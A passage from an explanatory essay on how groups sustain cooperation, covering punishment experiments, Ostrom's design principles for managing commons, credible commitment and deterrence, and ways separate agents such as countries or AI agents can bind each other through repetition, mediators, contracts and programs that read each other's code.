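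Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, but it lowered their earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what they earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everyone contributes everything. In the ten-person game with the tripled pot, this would be a fall from 242 units to 226. A second wave of experiments, meant to check predictions from the first, showed a smaller fall, from 0.72 to 0.68, which may have been chance.

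The effect of punishment differed greatly between versions of the game, which the averages don't show. In the second wave, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in the most favourable version and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in the least favourable. Whether punishment works therefore depends on the version, and a result from a single one, such as Fehr and Gächter's, is a poor guide to the others.

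The best predictor was whether players could chat. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled this information, their statistical model's error rose by 60 per cent. Scrambling the next most useful feature, whether tokens started in the common fund or in players' own accounts, raised it by 18 per cent. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk. This is a reason for caution about the fifty-round result, though nobody in the newer study played for that long. The amount a punished player lost for each coin the punisher spent made almost no difference to the predictions.

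Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results in twenty new versions. None of them outperformed the model, and the academics did no better than the public. Knowing which features matter is apparently not enough to predict how they combine.

Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talk may help because it lets a group agree on what counts as free riding and who will deal with it, but they didn't test this. The explanation would fit the earlier finding that fines alone do badly.

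### Punishing the people who contribute

Some people punish those who contribute as much as they do, or more. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in sixteen cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each token a punisher spent removed 3 from another member. These were the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

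| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Before punishment was possible, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston. Once it was possible, contributions nearly doubled in Boston but did not change in Muscat. Students punished free riders in every city, but in some cities they punished contributors almost as much. Students contributed less in cities where they punished contributors more. The power to punish made no significant difference to cooperation in five of the sixteen cities.

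Revenge is a likely reason some students punished contributors. Across the cities as a whole, students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round punished contributors more in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but they would naturally have suspected high contributors.

Students punished contributors more harshly in countries where surveys found people more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works best alongside good courts and police, and doesn't replace them. Their evidence is a correlation among sixteen groups of students, and the countries differ in many other ways. *Who punishes?* (Andrews, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that people who contributed more were consistently punished less. In several cities, though, this protection was too weak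 to make punishment useful.

### Choosing a punisher and paying for one

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided whether people could punish. In an experiment published in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let the participants decide. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European countries, and describe both the original and the repeat in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*.

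Groups of twelve people played thirty rounds, and at the start of each round every person chose between two communities, only one of which let members reward and punish each other. In the original experiment, which had 84 participants, only 37 per cent chose the community with sanctions in the first round, and they earned less than the rest. By the last round, 93 per cent had joined it. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, compared with 41.9 for the few who remained outside. Each member would earn 52 if everybody contributed fully and nobody spent anything on sanctions, so by then sanctions barely reduced earnings.

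The replication confirmed the main result in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of participants had chosen sanctions by the end, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, members of the group with sanctions didn't earn reliably more than outsiders. In all seven laboratories, more than half of the participants chose sanctions in the first round, so the early reluctance to join didn't reappear. But sanctions still lowered earnings for several rounds before people saw the benefit. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against extending the result to places with different traditions, and the Athens and Muscat figures support that warning.

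In those communities, the members punished each other and nobody had special authority. With a central punisher, members instead pay into a fund before they know whether anyone will free ride, and the fund pays for punishing those who do. Suppose a guard could make all ten players in the pot game contribute in full. This would be worth 200 units to the group, so a guard who charged 50 would leave it 150 better off. Each player would pay 5 and gain 20. But players could free ride on the guard's fee too, unless the guard also fined people for not paying it.

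In a 2012 experiment, Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski let participants choose between punishing others themselves and paying into a fund that would do it for them. When the fund punished only people who hadn't contributed to the shared project, participants tended to prefer doing the punishing themselves. When it also punished people who hadn't paid into the fund, they tended to prefer the fund.

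A group can gain more from hiring a central punisher than it spends. In *Gun for Hire* (2012), James Andreoni and Laura Gee let groups hire an enforcer who fined the lowest contributor just enough to make free riding unprofitable. Groups hired the enforcer more than 70 per cent of the time, and it raised their earnings by 15 to 40 per cent. Most of the gain came from people no longer punishing each other.

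The cost of running a system of fines affects whether people choose it more than it would if they compared only total earnings. Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran (2014) let groups vote on how to enforce contributions. Most voted for formal fines when the fines were large enough to deter free riding and the system cost only a small part of the gain from cooperation. When the system cost more but still left the group with a profit, most voted to punish each other informally instead.

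### Ostrom's villages

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom used studies by anthropologists, historians and others to compare communities that depended on a shared resource for their living. People in laboratory experiments have less at stake, because they play with money they were just given.

The Swiss village of Törbel shared its summer pastures for about five centuries. Its residents signed articles regulating their use in 1483, and a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. This limited each family's herd to what it could feed with hay from its own land, and neighbours could easily count the cows. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, so he had a reason to act without waiting for somebody else to do it. Hardin's herdsmen were also tempted to overgraze a shared pasture, but they had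 no rule limiting their herds and no official to enforce one.

Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, did less well. Its fishers caught fish from the beach with large nets and had an elaborate system of turns, which gave everyone a fair chance at the best times and places. Regulations also limited the number of nets. When fishing became more profitable, people with political connections added more nets, eventually bringing the total to about a hundred. Officials failed to enforce the limit, and the fishers lacked the authority to keep new nets off the beach themselves. Each net got fewer turns, so the fishers spent more and more on equipment to catch about the same amount of fish.

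Ostrom drew eight design principles from cases like these. She found them in most of the lasting arrangements, and they were missing or weak in the failures.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends |
| Rules that fit | Limits on use suit local conditions, and people's duties match their benefits |
| A say in the rules | Most people who live under the rules can help to change them |
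| Monitoring | Those who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones |
| Ways to settle disputes | Users have quick, cheap access to someone who can resolve a quarrel |
| The right to organise | Outside governments don't overrule the users' own institutions |
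| Nested organisation | In large systems, small groups manage local matters within larger groups |

Small first penalties make sense because people sometimes break rules by mistake or in an emergency, and a heavy fine can turn a loyal member against the group. The offender still learns from a small fine that someone is watching, and everyone else sees that they aren't the only ones keeping the rule.

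Ostrom chose cases whose outcomes she already knew, so her principles might have fit only those cases. In a 2010 review, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás checked the principles against 91 later studies and found them well supported. They recommended splitting three of the principles in two. For instance, they separated the boundaries of the user group from those of the resource, since a village may know who is allowed to fish but not where the fish go. The evidence for the principles is still mostly observational. A community whose members get on well may find it easier both to agree on monitoring and to preserve its forest, so monitoring may explain only part of the forest's preservation.

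### From a village to the world

Self-interest only partly explains why groups fail. People do stop contributing when others take advantage of them, and in Mawelle the owners of extra nets gained at their neighbours' expense. But groups with the same incentives had very different outcomes. *The nature of human altruism* (2003) describes how a few egoists can lead many altruists to defect in some settings, while in others a minority of altruists can force a selfish majority to cooperate. Punishing a contributor out of spite isn't selfish in the usual sense, since the punisher pays to do it. Groups in the laboratory did best when they could talk, stayed together and had chosen their own sanctions.

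Several of these conditions are hard to reproduce worldwide. The largest groups in the study by Alsobay and colleagues had twenty members, and Törbel had several hundred residents. Billions of people can't talk in one group chat or know one another's reputations. Governments can negotiate for them, which reduces the number of parties to about two hundred, but a government that signs an agreement still has to make its companies and citizens obey it.

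It is also harder to tell who did what. A villager can count cows on a path, but a government can hide a weapons programme, and nobody can trace a particular storm to a particular factory. In laboratory games where players sometimes see a false record of someone's contribution, ordinary punishment lowers earnings even in the long run.

States deal with each other repeatedly, since none of them can move away. But their governments change, and a new government may not feel bound by what the previous one promised. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. It paid no fine because the agreement doesn't impose any.

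Graduated sanctions may be the hardest of these conditions to carry over. A herdsman who grazes one cow too many does little harm, so his village can start with a small fine and see whether he improves. This works only if the group survives the first offence and can still punish the offender afterwards. When a single breach could do irreversible damage, or make the offender too powerful to punish, a small first penalty comes too late. The group then has to prevent the breach, which requires much closer monitoring than Törbel needed for its cows.

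## When does one party's credible commitment change the outcome?

To prevent a breach, a party has to influence people before they act, with a threat or promise about what will happen afterwards. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat or promise is effective only if carrying it out will be in the party's interest when the time comes, or if the party will no longer have a choice. A father who threatens to turn the car round and cancel the holiday usually meets neither condition, because he wants the holiday too and can still choose to keep driving.

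### Reasoning back from the last move

Game theorists use backward induction to test whether a promise is credible. They start with the last decision, work out what the person making it will prefer, and then repeat this for each earlier decision until they reach the first.

Suppose Ben and Ann play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, except that Ann sees Ben's choice before making hers. She promises to cooperate if he does. If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 2 by keeping her promise and 3 by breaking it. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. She will therefore defect whatever he does. Ben can work this out, so he defects too, and both get 1.

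If Ann had been unable to break her promise, Ben would have believed it and each would have ended with 2. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls coming up with this idea as a graduate student. He called it commitment and wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

People can also use credible commitment to take more than their share. Suppose Ann and Ben have to agree on how to divide 10 units and get nothing if they fail. If Ann can show that she can't accept less than 8, Ben does better to take 2 than to refuse. But if both have bound themselves to demand 8, they can't agree and both get nothing.

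### Plans that their makers will want to abandon

A government can have Ann's problem even if it wants exactly what its citizens want. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, but if people do, it will want to protect them with dams.

Suppose building houses by the river is worth 3 to the residents, dams cost 5, and a flood is certain and would do 8 in damage without dams. Once the houses are there, the government builds the dams, because spending 5 prevents a loss of 8. People foresee this and build, and the country ends up 2 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. If the government could bind itself never to build dams, anyone who built there would gain 3 and lose 8, so nobody would move there.

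Economists call the plan to build no dams time-inconsistent because it is best at the start but the government will want to abandon it later. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each decision is the best one at the time, given what has already happened and that the government will make later decisions the same way. Building the dams is consistent in this sense, but it leaves everyone worse off.

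Kydland and Prescott apply the same reasoning to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose that each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, which the government values at 4 units, and that inflation of *x* per cent does *x*²/2 units of harm. The government then does best to choose 4 per cent inflation whatever people expect, because beyond that rate the extra harm exceeds the extra gain. People therefore expect 4 per cent and set wages to match. Unemployment doesn't fall, and the country suffers 8 units of harm.

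The government in these examples isn't selfish, and Kydland and Prescott stress that it considers the whole future at every step. But by the time it decides whether to build the dams, it can no longer influence the people who have already built houses because they expected dams.

Patents show how a law can make a commitment credible. Once an invention exists, society gains if everyone may copy it, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent. Countries therefore promise patent protection in advance and keep the promise after the invention appears.

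A binding rule can still take account of circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in every case, such as never giving flood relief, from rules that specify in advance how the action will vary with circumstances. A rule of the second kind might offer relief only to people whose houses were built before the government published its flood map.

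### Ways to bind oneself

Ann gains 1 by breaking her promise to Ben. To make the promise credible, she needs either a penalty of more than 1 for breaking it or a way to make breaking it impossible. Making it impossible is the most direct approach. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so the enemy has to expect a fight. Ann could similarly hand her decision to a machine that copies whatever Ben does.

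She could also leave a deposit with someone who will keep it if she breaks her promise. A deposit of 1.5 would turn her gain of 1 from breaking the promise into a loss of 0.5. The person holding the deposit must be able to tell whether she kept her promise, and must be unwilling to secretly return the money if she didn't.

Delegation is a third method. *Commitment Tactics* quotes Schelling's description of union negotiators who persuade their members that management can afford a wage of $2. If the negotiators then settle for less, the members may strike or replace them, so the negotiators can truthfully tell management that they can't accept a lower wage.

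A reputation works like a deposit that people forfeit if they break a promise. Suppose Ann deals with a series of people who each know how she treated the earlier ones. Breaking a promise gains her 1 now but loses her 1 in every later dealing, because nobody will cooperate with her again. Keeping her word is better for her only if she expects more than one later dealing on average, so the chance of another dealing after each one must be above one half.

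Commitments are usually made credible through contracts or reputation. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out that contracts leave things out and are expensive to enforce, while reputation requires accurate monitoring and patience. For AI agents, they suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas of computer hardware that let outsiders verify which program is running. An agent running in one could commit to forgetting something it had learned, which a person can't do. However, researchers have demonstrated attacks that extract information from this kind of hardware.

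### Three commitments with the same payoffs

The effect of a commitment depends heavily on what the party commits to. The table shows Ben's payoffs under three commitments. In the last one, an outsider catches one in four defectors and fines them 6 units each, so the expected fine for defecting is 1.5 units.

| Commitment | Ben's payoff from cooperating | Ben's payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
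| Ann will cooperate whatever Ben does | 2 | 3 |
| Ann will copy Ben's choice | 2 | 1 |
| An outsider fines defectors, and Ann cooperates | 2 | 1.5 |
| An outsider fines defectors, and Ann defects | 0 | −0.5 |

If Ann commits to cooperating unconditionally, Ben still prefers 3 to 2 and defects. Ann gets 0, which is less than the 1 she would have had without the pledge. Tewolde and colleagues list this kind of commitment, along with non-binding talk, among the arrangements that can't resolve a social dilemma, because defecting remains the better choice. (Talk does help people in experiments, but for reasons that these payoffs leave out.)

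If Ann instead commits to copying Ben, he gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates out of self-interest, without making any commitment of his own. Even if he thinks she might break her promise after he cooperates, cooperating is still his better choice as long as he thinks she is more likely than not to keep it.

The only part of this pledge that needs backing is Ann's promise to cooperate if Ben cooperates, which she will be tempted to break. If he defects, she will want to defect anyway, since that gets her 1 instead of 0. With many real threats, the punishment is the part that needs backing, because it also hurts the punisher. The pledge also requires Ann to see Ben's choice before she makes hers, or she has nothing to copy. The exception is when each can inspect in advance how the other will decide, as computer programs sometimes can.

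An outside enforcer changes the payoffs for both players. It deters defection if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine exceeds the gain of 1 from defecting. If the enforcer catches one defector in four, the fine has to be more than 4. In the ten-person pot game, where free riding gains 7, the fine would have to be more than 28 at the same detection rate.

An enforcer can raise the fine instead of catching more people, but if it caught only one defector in a hundred, the fine in the two-person game would have to exceed 100, which many offenders couldn't pay. Large fines also do more harm when they fall on the innocent, and such mistakes make an even larger fine necessary. If the enforcer catches 25 per cent of defectors but also fines 5 per cent of cooperators by mistake, defecting raises the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 5 instead of 4.

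People are deterred by the chance of punishment they perceive, which may differ from the real chance. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* adds that, in classic deterrence theory, the speed of punishment matters as well as its likelihood and severity. It lists obstacles to protecting wildlife, including small budgets, weak political will and offenders who find new ways to avoid detection.

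In a stag hunt, an unconditional pledge is enough to change the outcome. If Ann commits to hunting the stag, Ben gets 2 by joining her and 1 by chasing a hare. She has no reason to break her word once he joins, so her pledge needs much less backing than it would in the prisoner's dilemma. Ben mainly has to hear it and believe it.

### Why a single enforcer doesn't wait for others

In the ten-person game, a contributor who spent 4 units on punishing a free rider got back only 3. A single enforcer acting for the whole group counts the 27 units that the nine contributors gain, minus the 7 that the free rider loses, so the group gains 20 from the 4 that the enforcer spends. There is no second-order free riding, because there are no other enforcers to wait for.

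Group size, which mattered so much for individual punishers, makes no difference here, because a group of a hundred would also gain 20.

Self-interest can be enough to motivate the enforcer. An official who received more than about 15 per cent of the contributors' 27 units would get back more than the 4 he spends. The official in Törbel who kept half of each fine had a similar incentive.

But a single enforcer can still face the same problem as the government with its flood plain. Punishing someone helps the group only if it changes what people do later. In the last round it changes nothing, so an enforcer who makes each decision afresh would save the 4 units by not punishing. If everybody knows when the game will end, they expect this and free ride in the last round, whatever happened earlier. Punishing anyone in the round before is then pointless too, and the same reasoning applies all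 the way back to the first round. The enforcer therefore needs a commitment of its own, which is harder to arrange for a ruler with nobody above it.

### Deterring ten people with one fine

Enforcers often lack the means to punish every offender. Suppose the enforcer in the ten-person game sees what everyone does but can impose only one fine of 20 per round. If all ten free ride and the enforcer picks one at random, each gains 7 from free riding and expects to lose only 2 to the fine, so they all continue. If the other nine contribute, a lone free rider would certainly be fined 20, so nobody free rides. Both outcomes are equilibria. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) finds that multiple equilibria arise naturally when authorities fix their resources in advance and can't expand them afterwards.

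The enforcer can get rid of the bad equilibrium by publishing a list of the ten names and committing to fine the first free rider on it. The woman at the top knows she would certainly be fined if she didn't contribute, so she contributes. The second person can work out that she will, and that he would therefore be the first free rider if he didn't, so he contributes too. The same reasoning applies to each name down to the tenth, so everyone contributes and the enforcer never has to impose the fine. In theory, the same fine could deter a thousand people.

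The reasoning fails if someone free rides anyway, perhaps because he expects nobody to notice or has miscalculated. He uses up the only fine, so everyone below him can free ride safely. Merely suspecting that someone higher up will free ride can also lead people to do so. Suppose each person thinks everyone above him has an independent 20 per cent chance of free riding regardless of the fine. The sixth person on the list then sees only a 33 per cent chance that all five people above him will contribute. His expected fine is about 6.6, less than the gain of 7, so the list deters only the first five people. If the suspected chance were 5 per cent, a longer list would deter the first 21, assuming each still gained 7 by free riding. The enforcer can reduce the problem by putting the people who are hardest to deter at the bottom.

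The people on the list may also conspire. In the pot game they have no reason to, because they all do better when everyone contributes. But suppose the list names ten factories, each of which saves 7 by dumping waste on people downstream. The first factory would lose 13 by dumping, after counting the fine. The other nine could pay it 1.5 each to dump, a total of 13.5, and each still come out 5.5 ahead.

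*The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) used game theory and computer simulations to study a less extreme version of this strategy. It found that concentrating punishment on selected offenders could move a group from high to low violation with less punishment than random enforcement. Warnings beforehand made concentration more effective. Both this result and the list depend on potential offenders being sufficiently deterrable.

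Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) gives the example of a school class that may end up well or badly behaved, with the same children and teacher, because of accidents early on. Kleiman adds that a greater capacity to punish can reduce the amount of punishment, and that a temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect. The ten-person game shows both effects. If all ten people free ride and the enforcer can fine only one of them, chosen at random, each round, it imposes the fine every round and changes nothing. If it can fine four, each free rider expects to lose 8 and does better to contribute. Once all ten contribute, the enforcer imposes no fines and can go back to a capacity of one fine per round.

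Acting early also helps. With one random fine per round, two free riders each expect to lose 10 and would do better to stop, but three each expect to lose less than 7. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, similarly argue that when illegal trade becomes more profitable, enforcement has more effect before the market has grown. They caution that their simple models leave out real-world complications.

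A threat can only deter people who know about it. According to *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications*, Kleiman recommended warning potential offenders first and then responding quickly and heavily to a few. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a review of policing programmes, quotes the criminologists Zimring and Hawkins, who compared a deterrent threat to advertising.

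### When others may misread the commitment

Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a small chance of misreading a commitment can destroy its value. The table gives the payoffs from one version of his example, with the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays B** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

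The follower does best by matching the leader's choice, and the leader gets 1 more from playing B than from playing A, whatever the follower does. If they choose at the same time, both play B and the leader gets 4. If the leader can visibly commit to A, the follower matches it and the leader gets 5.

Suppose that the follower sees the leader's choice correctly only 99 per cent of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader has played A will treat any sign of B as an error and still play A. The leader can then play B and get 6, so full commitment to A is no longer an equilibrium. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to play B, as if no commitment had been possible.

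Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. In another equilibrium of the same game, the leader plays A 99 per cent of the time. The follower always plays A after a sign of A, and does so about half the time after a sign of B. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.99, almost as much as with perfect visibility. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculates that an equilibrium with a high level of commitment exists as long as the signal is at least 75 per cent accurate.

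Later work also suggests that Bagwell's result is fragile. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with a similar game in which experienced players didn't behave as he predicted. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the follower can pay for a more accurate signal.

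Commitment can therefore still be useful despite small errors, but only if the follower keeps responding to evidence. If Ben were so sure of Ann's pledge that he stopped checking it, she could gain 1 by leaving herself free to break it.

### When one party offers to pay

Ann might also try to change Ben's choice by promising to pay him if he cooperates. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, found that binding promises of this kind don't always lead to the best outcome, even when everyone has full information and making the promises costs nothing.

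In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two contributors get 2 each, two free riders get 0, a lone contributor gets −1 and a lone free rider gets 4. If each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, it is an equilibrium for both to contribute. But either player can gain by changing their promise. Suppose Ben still offers Ann 2 for contributing, but Ann instead offers him slightly more than 1 for each contribution that either of them makes. If Ann free rides, Ben now does slightly better by contributing than by free riding. If Ann contributed too, she would collect Ben's 2 but owe him for both contributions. She therefore free rides and ends with almost 3, rather than the 2 she would get under the original promises. Ben could gain in the same way, so the efficient promises, in which each offers 2, aren't an equilibrium.

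Whether unilateral payments fail in this way depends on the size of the payoffs. In Jackson and Wilkie's game, a player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator but has to pay only about 1 to keep the other cooperating. With Ann and Ben's payoffs, both amounts are 1, so if Ann paid Ben to cooperate and then defected, she would end with about 2, no more than she gets from mutual cooperation. Cooperation can then survive by Jackson and Wilkie's test. Each player could promise to pay the other 1 if the player making the promise defects while the other cooperates, which works like a deposit.

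In games where players want to coordinate, these promises can lead them to the better outcome. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. The first player promises to pay the second 2 if the first chooses B and the second chooses A. Choosing A is now better for the second player whatever the first player does, so the first chooses A too and never has to pay.

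Restricting the kinds of promises players can make also changes the result. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* describes an experiment in which players could only offer to pay each other for cooperating. In these games, any payments consistent with mutual cooperation turned the dilemma into a coordination game, so the players still had to trust each other to choose the better equilibrium. Contracts that take effect only when both sides accept them avoid some of these difficulties.

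### Threats carried out by mistake

A commitment that nobody can cancel may punish someone who has done nothing wrong. Suppose the machine copying Ben's choice misreads it one time in ten. Ben then expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting, so he still cooperates. If it misreads him more than one time in four, he does better by defecting. Ben also has reason to ask who checks the machine, because Ann gains from its errors, getting 3 whenever it defects against a cooperator by mistake.

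Errors do more harm when the threatened penalty is severe. If a false alarm one time in a hundred triggers a penalty of 100, a cooperator loses an average of 1 per round, which cancels the gain from mutual cooperation. If detection is reliable, a penalty of 2 would also deter defection, and a cooperator would lose only 0.02 per round to false alarms.

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missile launches that had never happened. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A device that retaliated automatically would have made the Soviet threat more credible, but it might have started a nuclear war that night. Leaving a person to check the alarm makes such a mistake less likely, but it lets an attacker hope that the person won't retaliate.

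### A checklist

The table gives five conditions for a commitment to secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The figures are for Ann and Ben's payoffs, and each applies when the other conditions hold.

| Condition | What it requires | With Ann and Ben's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to bind | The party can't break its word, or would lose by doing so | Ann loses more than 1 by breaking her promise |
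| Visibility | The other party learns of the commitment before choosing and believes it | Ben thinks Ann is more likely than not to keep her promise |
| Conditional content | Cooperators get a better response than defectors | Ann copies Ben instead of always cooperating |
| Sufficient power | The response outweighs the gain from defecting | The expected fine is more than 1 |
| Correct information | The party can usually tell who cooperated | Ann misreads Ben less than one time in four |

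In a stag hunt, a party needs to meet only the first two conditions, and the first is easy to meet. None of the five conditions requires the rule to be a good one. A party that meets all five could also make Ben hand over his savings, if it could threaten him with something worse.

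## Can separate agents bind one another without a ruler above them?

Most of the commitments described so far relied on an outside party, such as a court, an official who imposed fines or someone who held a deposit. Countries have no such authority above them, and AI agents that work for rival companies may not have one either. Game theorists have found several ways for players to bind each other without one. The players can meet repeatedly, delegate to a mediator, sign a contract, or send computer programs that read each other's code before choosing.

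### Repetition

Suppose that Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and that after each round there is a chance δ of another. Both retaliate for good after a single defection, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. If neither ever defects, each expects a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If Ben defects now, he gets 3. Ann then defects in every later round, so Ben does best to defect too and gets 1 each time. His expected total is

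3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least one half. Ann faced the same threshold when she had a reputation to protect.

Ann needs no one to make her carry out her threat, because once she expects Ben to defect for good, defecting is her best choice too. But both would then get only 1 a round when they could have 2, so they would be tempted to forgive each other and start again. If Ben expects that, the threat no longer deters him.

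Repetition can sustain much more than plain cooperation. According to the folk theorem, a pattern of play can be an equilibrium if it gives each player a higher average payoff than the others could hold them down to, provided that further rounds are likely enough. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. In the prisoner's dilemma, the others can hold a player down to 1. Ann and Ben could settle into a repeating pattern in which both cooperate for two rounds and Ann alone defects in the third. She averages 2.33 and he averages 1.33. If the chance of another round is above about 83 per cent, Ben does better to keep to this pattern than to break it.

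In large groups, mistakes are a bigger problem than temptation. In the ten-person pot game, a free rider gains 7 once and then loses 20 in every later round if the others stop contributing, so contributing is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least about 26 per cent. This threshold never exceeds one third, however large the group. But under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. If each person fails to contribute by mistake in one round out of a hundred, two people can expect about 50 rounds before the first mistake, ten people about 10, and a hundred people fewer than 2.

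A shorter punishment does less damage. Ann and Ben could defect for two rounds after any defection and then return to cooperating, which deters defection if δ is above about 62 per cent. In a group of a hundred, though, even two-round punishments would take up more than half of all rounds and fall on everybody. A group can avoid this by punishing only the offender, but then someone has to do the punishing, which brings back the second-order free-rider problem.

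Poor monitoring also makes repetition a weaker deterrent. If only one defection in four is detected, Ben gains 1 for certain by defecting and has a one-in-four chance of losing 1 in every later round. The chance of another round then has to be at least 80 per cent to deter him.

If partners change from round to round, players need records as well. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can still be an equilibrium under a norm of good and bad standing like the Shunners'. To apply the norm, Ann has to know whether Ben's last partner deserved what Ben did, which depends on how that partner had treated others, and so on back to the start. If the records show only Ben's own dealings, they prove a weaker kind of equilibrium, which may rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

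### Mediators

A mediator here is a third party that chooses on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan it published in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can plan to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. The table shows Ben's payoffs.

| | Ann delegates | Ann cooperates herself | Ann defects herself |
|---|---|---|---|
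| **Ben delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Ben cooperates himself** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Ben defects himself** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Ben never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and he does better if Ann delegates too. He doesn't need to trust her, because the mediator protects him if she doesn't delegate. Mutual delegation is therefore an equilibrium, even if they play only once.

Unlike a ruler, this mediator has no power over people who don't delegate to it. But those who do must be unable to withdraw once they see that the other person has delegated, and they must trust the mediator to follow its plan. A mediator that secretly favoured Ann could cooperate on Ben's behalf and defect on hers.

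A larger group also has to decide what happens if someone stays out. If the mediator contributes to the pot only when all ten people delegate, one person who refuses can leave everyone with 10 units. If it needs only nine, a single holdout gets 37 while the nine get 27 each, so everybody would like to be the holdout. A navigation app, which Tewolde and colleagues give as an everyday example of a mediator, has an easier task because it can route whichever drivers use it.

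### Contracts

Ann and Ben could instead sign a contract under which each pays the other 1.5 if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2. If Ann defects alone, she gets 3 but pays Ben 1.5, so she ends with 1.5. If both defect, no one pays and each gets 1. Each now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and any payment above 1 would have the same effect. In the ten-person game, each contributor need only collect 0.8 from every other player, because a free rider then gives up nine payments, or 7.2, to gain 7.

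The contract takes effect only if both players accept it. This avoids the problem in Jackson and Wilkie's game, where a player could profit by changing her own offer while the other player's offer stayed in force. Under a contract, a changed offer is a new proposal, which the other player can refuse.

Like a deposit, a contract needs an outsider who can check what each party did and enforce any payment owed. The parties also need a form of payment that they both value. Tewolde and colleagues point out that they often lack one, for example when all a person could offer is a keepsake that means little to anyone else. A contract therefore still needs an authority, but it limits that authority's job to applying one agreement and transferring one payment.

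People often make conditional commitments of this sort. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a working paper on commitment in games, describes a legal contract as a promise by each side to honour the deal if the other does. It also cites research on shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A rival then gains nothing by undercutting them, and in the models the paper cites, every seller does best by charging the monopoly price, which solves the sellers' dilemma but leaves customers paying more.

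### Programs that read each other

Ann and Ben might not need a court or a second round if each could see how the other was going to decide. Tennenholtz (2004) formalized this idea in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Because a program's instructions can be stored as text, one program can compare itself with the other.

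Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Ben submits anything else, the texts differ and Ann's program defects, so he gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, even though they play only once.

Tennenholtz extended this to any number of players. If one player's program differs from the rest, the others hold that player's payoff as low as they can. The possible outcomes are essentially those the folk theorem gives for repeated games, even though this game is played only once.

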